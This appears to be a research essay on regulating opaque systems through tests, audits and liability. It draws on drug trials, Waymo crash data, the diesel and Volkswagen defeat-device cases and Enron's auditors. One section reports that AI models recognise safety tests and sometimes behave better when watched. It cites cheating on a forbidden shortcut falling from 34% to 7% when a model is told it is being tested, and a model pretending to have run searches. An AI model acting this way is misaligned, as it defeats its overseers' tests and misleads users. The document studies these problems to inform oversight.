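# Regulating opaque systems through their external behaviour: tests, audits, limits, shutdowns, liability and reserves

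## Opaque systems and the points where a rule can take hold

Governments regulate many things that nobody fully understands. Stock exchanges produce prices that no one can predict, drug agencies approve some medicines before anyone knows how they work, and companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) models whose answers their own engineers cannot explain. A system is opaque if people can observe its outputs but nobody, including its makers, can reliably trace why it produced them.

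Rules for opaque systems have to work mostly from outside. An external constraint governs what a system does, where people may use it, or who pays when it causes harm, without regulating its inner workings. Examples include the test a medicine must pass before sale, the automatic pause an exchange imposes when prices fall too fast, and a law that makes a manufacturer pay for injuries.

### Secrecy, complexity and emergence

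Opacity has more than one source, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Sometimes the owner refuses to disclose the system. COMPAS, a program that some US courts consult at sentencing, estimates whether a defendant will offend again. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if trade-secret law did not prevent it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed the program's use, with written warnings and a ban on letting the score decide the sentence. An order to disclose would remove most of this opacity.

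Complexity can make a system opaque even when nobody is hiding anything, because there is too much to examine. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Rost notes that FDA reviewers can examine any one of them, but that the whole collection strains the agency. Ranking the devices by risk helps, but leaves those ranked lowest unexamined.

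Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), uses "emergence" to describe systems whose components may be quite visible while the reasons for a particular output remain obscure. Disclosure does little to help with such systems, because there is no hidden explanation to disclose.

### A market, a medicine and an AI model

A share price is emergent in this sense. Danzig doubts that people have put so much effort into any other subject with so little success as into predicting stock markets, and even the next day's newspapers disagree about why prices moved. He adds that a predictable market would be pointless, because people value markets for turning scattered information into a price that nobody could have worked out alone. Regulators largely accept this. They require companies to publish accounts in a standard form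 and try to keep corrupt information out of the market, but they do not require anyone to explain how it arrives at its prices.

Medicines can be opaque too. In Danzig's example, if a disease appears less often in a vaccinated group than in a matched unvaccinated one, doctors can infer that the vaccine is useful, with a confidence that depends on the statistics. The comparison doesn't show how or why the vaccine works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

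A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. As Dean Ball explains in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a program converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights to predict the next word. The weights start out random, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them when predictions are wrong, until the predictions improve. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training more formally. Developers choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer (by squaring the difference, for instance), and the training program searches for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data. The usual method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Developers then test the model on data they had held back, but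 they never write down the rule by which it answers.

Ball points out that researchers can measure everything inside such a network with perfect precision and still lack an explanation of it. Stein and Raidl similarly argue that designers with full access to the training process may not understand how it arrived at its result, because tiny differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment feeds back into the next, and the outcome depends on the particular training data. Removing these features would fundamentally change how machine learning works, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. This philosophical argument, which draws an analogy with complex systems in nature, gives reason to doubt that secrecy is the whole problem, but it does not settle how much researchers can learn by inspecting a model's internals.

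### Who needs to understand the system

Danzig groups markets, bureaucracies and machines together. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs (prices, entries on a form, bits) and finds patterns in them that no individual could. People have lived with markets and bureaucracies for centuries, and how much opacity they have tolerated has depended on their role.

Subjects are the people whom a system assesses, such as an applicant for a driving licence or a worker whose wage a market sets. They seldom care how the system works. Danzig argues that they are angry because it misjudges them, as when a form has no box for their circumstances. Users employ a system for their own ends and readily accept its opacity; few drivers, for example, could say what an automatic gearbox does. Partners have a harder job because they must combine the machine's output with considerations that the machine does not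 take into account. If a military system identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, an officer must still consider whether there is a war and whether a response short of a missile would be enough. Partners need to know where the machine tends to go wrong, and Danzig would require more training and certification for them than for ordinary users, as aviation authorities do for pilots.

Overseers, who design or regulate the system, suffer most from its opacity. Their work requires them to distrust it, and they have to face the complexity that everyone else can avoid. A general demand for "explainable AI" therefore overlooks how much people's needs differ. A patient, a radiologist and a medical regulator would each want something different from an explanation, and the patient may want a fair hearing more than any explanation.

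Danzig recommends that overseers treat machines more as a government department treats junior officials. The department trains and examines its recruits, but it decides how far to trust them mostly by watching them work, through probation, supervision and audit, and it promotes or removes them accordingly. He argues that overseers should grant machines powers conditionally, keep reviewing the record, and widen or withdraw permissions as experience suggests. Engineers normally test a machine against a specification, approve it, and afterwards check mainly for wear. Danzig thinks this is the wrong procedure for systems that change and that meet situations nobody foresaw.

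The analogy has weaknesses. An official's good record belongs to the same person who will do the next job, but an AI company may replace a model within months with one that has different weights, and it is unclear how much of the old record carries over. Every copy of a model also shares the same fault, so a faulty model can harm more people than one careless official can. Danzig reports no trial of his method on machines, and his picture of machine learning as correlation without any grasp of causes has become outdated since January 2022. The case for watching systems in use still holds, because it rests only on the premise that a test before release cannot cover every situation that comes after.

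Danzig is less hopeful about who will supervise these systems. He observes that new technologies attract little regulation while little depends on them, and that rules then follow a public trauma, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission followed the crash of 1929 and new financial regulation followed the crisis of 2008. Armed forces have had centuries to work out how to supervise soldiers, but regulators of AI will have far less time, and AI will be changing their agencies in the meantime. In the United States, bodies as different as the securities and aviation regulators were already debating their own rules. His most practical complaint is that far more is spent on the technology than on the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who will have to check it, and an audit requirement achieves little in a country without auditors who understand models.

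### Three types of standard

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

Rules at the acting stage include design standards, which prescribe how a firm must build a product. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of requiring a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that makes a car's exhaust less toxic. A performance standard applies at the output stage. It sets a measurable result, such as an emission limit, and leaves the means to the firm. In practice the two can overlap. A US court remarked in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. Montgomery and colleagues think the court lacked imagination, because infrared equipment may one day be cheaper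 than lamps. But a performance standard can also be so loose that an inspector has nothing to measure. One of the group often heard "Be safe" described as the purest performance standard at the US Federal Aviation Administration.

A process rule applies at the planning stage and requires a firm to plan, document and manage its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and food is one of their main cases. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stayed within it. Firms choose the limits and methods themselves. Inspectors can review the plan and records, and may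 take their own samples.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends on how similar the firms are and how cheaply the government can measure the harm. A design standard can work where firms use much the same stable technology. Where measurement is cheap, a performance standard usually achieves the goal at lower cost. Process rules are for cases where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, but they give the public weaker assurance. For example, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a plan for using less of them but does not require them to follow it.

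Large AI models seem to be part of that remainder. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) calls fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and favours process rules, because, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), AI is too varied for prescriptive rules. The European Union's AI Act also relies on process rules. It sorts systems into classes and requires developers of "high-risk" systems to complete safety procedures before deployment. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats the Act as a clear example of process regulation, but criticises it for specifying the procedures in such detail and for covering both too much and too little.

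By contrast, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that almost all current AI standards concern process, when they should state what a system must demonstrably be able to do. A public body would first set a tolerable level of failure, as experts did in aviation with a figure of one in a billion, and developers would then have to show that they meet it. No major jurisdiction has chosen such a figure for AI. The objection to process standards has force, since a firm can keep perfect records about a dangerous product. But the proposal assumes that someone can count the failures, and it is often unclear what a failure is for a model that answers questions on any subject.

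Design standards are the least effective kind of rule for opaque systems. Nobody can prescribe the weights that would make a model safe, because nobody knows which weights those are. A regulator can still require safeguards around the model, such as a log of its actions or a way to switch it off.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

When to regulate is a separate choice. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, find that some technologies were regulated early and others only after they had spread. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, and by 1906 governments were meeting in Berlin to regulate it, because the airwaves can carry only a limited number of stations. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but US regulation arrived only in 1910, after thousands of companies had begun connecting customers; copper wire, unlike spectrum, was in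 theory unlimited. Today, when regulators require approval in advance, the usual reason is safety, as with medicines, medical devices and trials of driverless cars.

Governments regulated the internet as they had the telephone, dealing with individual harms piecemeal, while a few large platforms came to set the rules. Black and Murray consider the result a failure, and in 2019 they feared that AI would go the same way. The AI Act has partly addressed that concern.

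Since type and timing are independent, a regulator worried about car exhaust has at least six options:

| | Before sale | After a failure or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | No approval without the required type of converter | Recall of cars that lack it |
| Performance standard | A sample car must pass an emissions test | Fines if cars on the road exceed the limit |
| Process rule | The regulator reviews the maker's plan for controlling emissions | The maker must find the cause and revise the plan |

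Liability also acts after harm, but it need not tell the maker how to build anything. A court orders the maker to pay the people hurt by the fumes, and the prospect of paying may make the maker somewhat more careful beforehand. Rules that act before harm depend on someone being able to predict it, which is harder when the system is opaque. Even for cars, the test can mislead, as the diesel emissions scandals showed. Rules that act afterwards can rely on what happened, but they are a poor choice for risks of what Black and Murray call "deep regret", such as risks to life.

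### The objection that nothing is wholly inscrutable

Some scholars think this concedes too much. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, calls the purely opaque computer system a category error, because people build and deploy systems for a purpose. If they chose a system, they judged it adequate to that purpose and must have had grounds for doing so. A regulator can demand to see those grounds, whatever goes on inside the machine. Kroll would call it malpractice for a company to apply a learning program to data without asking what the result should capture, and would not accept the system's opacity as an excuse.

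He points to two kinds of evidence. One is the design record, which covers what the makers required, which alternatives they rejected, and why. In fields such as aviation and medical devices, it can include an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as intended. The other is the system's inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica used this second kind of evidence, without having the vendor's formula, to find that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

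Kroll seems right about responsibility. He also claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism, but this is hard to reconcile with Stein and Raidl, who describe designers with full access who still do not understand the training. Kroll himself grants that not all systems are easy to analyse and that makers must design them to be. The purpose of a large model is also hard to define. A bank uses a credit-scoring program to score credit, and a regulator can ask whether it does that properly. The maker of a general-purpose model, however, sells it to people who will use it for programming, legal questions or companionship, and cannot have judged it adequate for each of those uses.

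Opacity thus limits the choice of rules, but it does not excuse anyone from responsibility. A regulator can still order a shutdown, as Rost observes, without understanding the system's internal architecture. Kroll notes that doctors cannot foresee how every patient will respond, but the law still punishes those who fall below the accepted standard of care. Similarly, when a company decides to release a model it cannot explain, a regulator can ask what evidence supported that decision.

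## Performance standards and what a test can show

When nobody can explain how a product works, a test of what it does is usually the best evidence for releasing it. A performance standard turns such a test into a legal requirement. The regulator chooses an outcome, a test that measures it, a passing threshold, and a sample to test. If the sample passes, the regulator infers that the product will do about as well in ordinary use.

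For car exhaust, the outcome might be the amount of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The test is a laboratory run with instruments on the tailpipe, the threshold is a maximum amount per mile, and the sample is a few cars that represent everything the factory will build. The riskiest step is inferring emissions on the road from laboratory results. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, calls it a crucial assumption that a rule will achieve outcomes close to those it mandates. If it does not, the money that firms save by choosing their own methods may come at the public's expense.

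### Why drug trials work without a known mechanism

Doctors prescribe tricyclic antidepressants and lithium without knowing for certain why they help. Scherer (2017) argues in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* that people can accept such drugs because their makers must test them before sale.

The strongest test is a randomised trial. In a drug trial, researchers assign volunteers at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a dummy pill. With enough volunteers, the two groups will be much alike in age, diet, genes and every other influence, including those nobody has thought of. A difference in results that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the drug. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people on the dummy pill have a heart attack, compared with 100 of 1,000 on the drug. The drug has cut the risk by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2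 points to about 8. A regulator can approve the drug on that evidence without knowing what it does inside the body.

This works because medicines are convenient to test. The product is stable, so a tablet sold ten years later contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial. The label lists which patients the drug is for, and the trial can recruit people like them. Doctors can also count outcomes such as heart attacks and agree on whether one has occurred.

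Scherer goes too far in writing that testing would very likely have exposed any hidden dangers. That is true of common side effects, but if a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one case.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

The same problem affects any system that has passed all its tests. Suppose it fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

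(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the system could still fail about once in 3,333 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that would be about 30,000 failures a day.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 100 million uses a day |
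|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 a day |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 300 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 every ten days |

These are upper bounds, not forecasts. The true rate may be zero, but the test alone cannot establish that. One failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 2,100. The last row matches the aviation figure that *Bounding the Black Box* offers as a model for AI, and few testers could carry out 3 billion runs.

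The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. A tester who runs the same 100 questions 100 times each has 10,000 runs but learns very little about any other question, and repeating the same questions more times does not help.

### Driverless cars as a test in use

Driverless cars show how much a performance measure can establish in favourable conditions. Crashes are easy to recognise, they can be counted per distance driven, and the resulting rate can be compared with that of human drivers. US law also requires operators to report crashes.

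By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compared their record with what average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction in injury crashes was especially large at intersections, where the cars had 15 against an expected 404, and smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where they had 88 against 169.

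The comparison required some judgement. The US road safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure, although the unreported share may vary by city. Waymo also adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but lacked the data to adjust for the time of day. The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo approves each software release separately, so the total combines the records of different versions.

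Independent evidence agrees, except in Austin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses cover different years and count different crashes, so they need not contradict each other, but they show how much the percentage depends on which crashes are counted. It seems safe to conclude that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

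Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare, at roughly one for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the rule of three, even a fleet that had covered 271 million miles without a death would only have shown that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million, which is close to the human average. Waymo also had to put cars on the road to obtain its figures. It relies on a separate safety assessment before each release and does not claim that the crash record alone shows that the cars are "safe enough".

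### How manufacturers passed tests and still caused harm

The measurement of Waymo's cars covers all their driving, so the company cannot design them to perform well only during a test. Most performance standards use a separate test, which gives firms an incentive to design for it.

In the 1990s, US makers of heavy-duty diesel engines had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force) and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their computers changed the settings to improve fuel economy and responsiveness, and emissions rose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement in the agency's enforcement history. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that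 the trucks released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths.

The manufacturers denied that they had installed "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls outside the test. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the EPA, notes that the engines met the agency's standards on its own test, using electronic controls that it had approved. This suggests that the test was partly at fault, though it does not excuse the pollution. The test covered a limited set of operating conditions, and the manufacturers had little reason to keep emissions low in any others.

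Volkswagen's case was worse. Its cars' computers apparently detected when the car was connected to laboratory equipment. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. The company had a commercial motive, according to AEI, an American think tank. Volkswagen had chosen a device that traps nitrogen oxides but burns extra fuel to clean itself. Using other manufacturers' system would have meant redesigning its small cars and repeating their crash certification. The law expressly prohibited defeat devices, yet the deception lasted nearly seven years. It was discovered only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

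A test can mislead even when nobody cheats. When US carmakers first designed air bags, the required test used a crash dummy the size of an average adult man. The air bags inflated with a force suited to a man of that size, and they killed children and smaller adults in accidents that were otherwise minor. The air bags had met the standard, but the regulator had chosen a test that left out many of the people who sit in the front seat. The regulator later required dummies of several sizes.

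Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance rule can only be as effective as its test. In their longer study of the diesel cases, *The Law of the Test*, they argue that the flexibility that makes these rules attractive also encourages firms to pass the test in ways that defeat its purpose. Regulators therefore have to anticipate how firms will respond to a test and keep looking for signs of evasion after a product passes.

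Road tests are the most direct remedy because they remove the gap between the laboratory and ordinary driving. Traffic and weather vary, which makes these tests less repeatable, so the threshold needs some allowance for chance. Inspectors can also take cars from dealers without warning and vary the test conditions, so that a manufacturer cannot prepare a special sample or tune an engine to a known routine. Honest firms then find it harder to know in advance whether they comply, but a regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the limit and the range of conditions while keeping the particular test secret.

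### Testing a product with no fixed use

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, lack most of the properties that make drug trials informative. A drug is labelled for particular patients, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so testers cannot describe a population from which to draw a random sample.

The nearest thing to a road test for a large language model (LLM) is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the new model had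 used. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the results with their forecasts from the replays. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for the latest model in the study, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error concerned replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

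Most AI safety tests do not produce a rate that anyone can check afterwards, so even a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three is an advance, though it would be poor engineering in aviation. The main obstacle to using the method in regulation is access to real conversations. These are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error grew from a factor of about 1.75 to about 2.4, which may be good enough for a rough outside check, at least of chatbots. Agents that run programs and edit files are harder to replay because the tester must also reconstruct the computer systems around them.

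### Frequent updates and deliberate attackers

Models also change much faster than drugs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card reporting the model's test results with each major release. It issued cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, a shorter period than a single clinical trial often takes.

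Developers save time by drawing on their assessment of one model when they assess the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 refers to the earlier assessment of Fable 5, a model the company considered very unlikely to pursue harmful aims of its own. It adds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying properties. Drug regulators approve generics on somewhat similar grounds, but a chemist can confirm that a generic contains the same compound as the original drug. No equivalent test can confirm that two different sets of weights will behave alike.

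A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, and largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions that its Claude app gives the model. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of weights and instructions, and a company can change the instructions in an afternoon. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, possibly in part because of such changes.

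The rule of three applies to failures that occur at random, but an attacker deliberately searches for an input that makes the model fail and can then reuse and share it. A failure that would occur once in a billion ordinary conversations may then occur whenever someone wants it to. Testers therefore hire people to attack the model, which measures the effort an attack takes rather than a failure rate. Anthropic, for example, judges that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is useful to know, but it may stop being true when a more skilled attacker arrives or someone publishes a new technique.

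### Catastrophes too rare to appear in a sample

Some people worry most about extremely rare and extremely harmful failures, such as a model helping to cause a major disaster. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, as pollsters do when they interview extra members of a small group. This could help with dangers that testers already know where to look for, but it would not reveal a failure that depends on an ability or tool that no earlier model had.

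Evaluators often ask instead whether a model is capable of causing the disaster at all. If it is not, the failure rate does not matter. This argument is strong for weak models but becomes harder to make as models improve. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

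Developers' own statements about catastrophic risk are also judgements. In a system card of September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) as "low" rather than "very low". It attributed the change, already discussed in its August risk report, to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It was reasonable to revise the assessment in response to evidence, but no count of failures separates "very low" from "low", so a regulator could not enforce a threshold in those terms.

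### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise a test, but AI models seem to gain this ability as they become more capable, without any instruction from their makers. Researchers usually call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness"; a plainer term is "test recognition".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Because the researchers asked the question directly, they regard these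 scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted.

Chinese AI models can also recognise safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for test recognition. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

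A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is growing evidence that it sometimes does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. Reading a model's written reasoning does not reveal every case, since Anthropic reported that recognition in Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, the company also used tools that read the model's internal activity, and had a judge model assess whether recognition had shaped a substantive choice. The judge model found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect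 of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognition made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that models can behave better when told they are being tested, which is more worrying for a regulator than if they behaved worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, using a single task, and calls it very tentative. Still, Volkswagen's cars also behaved better when the signs of a test were present.

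Evidence from OpenAI points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved the results if the description was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it infers its examiners want than on whether it recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly cites research in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did when they didn't say so.

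The studies use different models and tasks, and nobody yet has a general estimate of how test recognition affects behaviour. If it always improved behaviour, a regulator could treat test scores as a best case and demand a margin of safety, but no simple correction exists if it can either raise or lower scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

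A ban on defeat devices would not solve this, because nobody installed one. Making tests more realistic is more promising. In the OpenAI replay study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of runs from standard tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of test recognition beside every safety result. Regulators could go further and require developers to report the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, which OpenAI has begun to track.

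Tests can also be built from real failures. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after a series of incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something real. However, such a test can only be built after the first failure.

### Harms that outcome tests measure well

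The difficulties above are much smaller for harms that are common, occur in ordinary use and can be recognised from a single reply. Examples include invented facts, flattery, offensive content and refusals of harmless requests. A fault that affects 1 conversation in 1,000 will appear about 100 times in a sample of 100,000, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. Developers already track several of these faults from one model to the next. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 invented facts and flattered users markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly more often discouraging or moralising.

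Some common harms are hard to grade. Williams and colleagues caution that detecting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and future models may reason less openly. An invented court case is easier to score because anyone can check whether the case exists.

AI systems with a narrow purpose are even better candidates for performance standards. A program that looks for one disease in X-rays has a defined group of patients and an outcome that doctors can confirm later, and its maker can freeze the software between approvals. A regulator could test it almost as it would test a drug. For a general-purpose model, the closest equivalent would be numerical limits on the rates of a few well-defined faults, such as invented legal citations per 100,000 answers to legal questions. Inspectors would need to measure these rates again after each update, using conversations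 that the developer did not choose.

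## Audits by independent examiners

A company that tests its own product chooses the test, runs it, and decides how much of the result to publish. An audit gives at least some of that work to an outsider. It requires a standard, evidence, an independent examiner, a written opinion, and a consequence if the opinion is unfavourable. When accountants audit a company, for example, the standard is a body of accounting rules, and the evidence includes invoices, contracts and letters from the company's bank. The auditors state whether the accounts give a fair picture. If their opinion is unfavourable, lenders and investors may leave and the regulator may intervene.

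Outside examination of AI companies has lacked most of these elements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as one in which outsiders use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper concluded that nobody was yet doing this in full at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. Those who saw more worked under private contracts, and developers could influence the timing, the scope and what was published. Evaluators also assessed a model only once, although the company kept changing it. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work from an audit requirement, which is a reason to read its recommendations with some care.

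### Auditing the firm or the system

A process audit examines how a firm manages its risks, while a behaviour audit examines how its product behaves. In a meat plant, a process audit would check the hazard plan and the temperature records, and a behaviour audit would test samples for bacteria. At an AI company, a process audit might check whether staff ran the tests promised in the safety policy and who can overrule them. A behaviour audit might measure how often the model helps with a cyberattack.

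Process audits can turn into checks of paperwork, and New York's courts offer a small example. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the state's rules and guidelines on lawyers' use of AI. These documents call for error rates and lists of tools to avoid, but nobody has produced this evidence, so the rules rely on training, checklists and careful human review. A lawyer could follow every step, and an auditor could confirm it, without either of them knowing how often a program overlooks the controlling case.

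A behaviour audit can describe a system accurately and still miss risks in how the company operates. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may run internal models with wider permissions than its public one, or change a filter the week after the audit. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, where an unannounced training run would leave traces. A company-wide audit seems right for the gravest risks, though it costs much more and depends more on judgement. For a narrow fault, such as invented legal citations, a behaviour audit is probably enough.

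### Enron and the paying client

Financial auditing shows how an examiner can lose independence. Enron, a US energy company, used partnerships to keep debts off its accounts and collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so refusing to approve the accounts could have cost it both fees.

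Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US auditors largely supervised one another through peer review. The Act created a non-profit board to register the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and fine them. It also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and transferred the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

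The company still pays its auditor, however. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) mention this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and add that they knew of no enacted reform, in any field, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

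A client can apparently influence the auditors who handle its account even when their firm could easily survive losing it. Enron supplied less than 1% of the roughly $9 billion that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned worldwide, though a much larger share of the Houston office's income. Andersen therefore doesn't quite fit the explanation of Brundage and colleagues, who blame Enron, and the later collapse of the German payments company Wirecard, on auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This influence may be more troubling for AI, because an AI evaluator with only three or four possible clients is in a weaker position than Andersen was.

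It is hard to say how much the 2002 reforms improved audits, because they applied to listed companies generally and left few similar companies for comparison. An experiment in India provides much better evidence of what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they examine.

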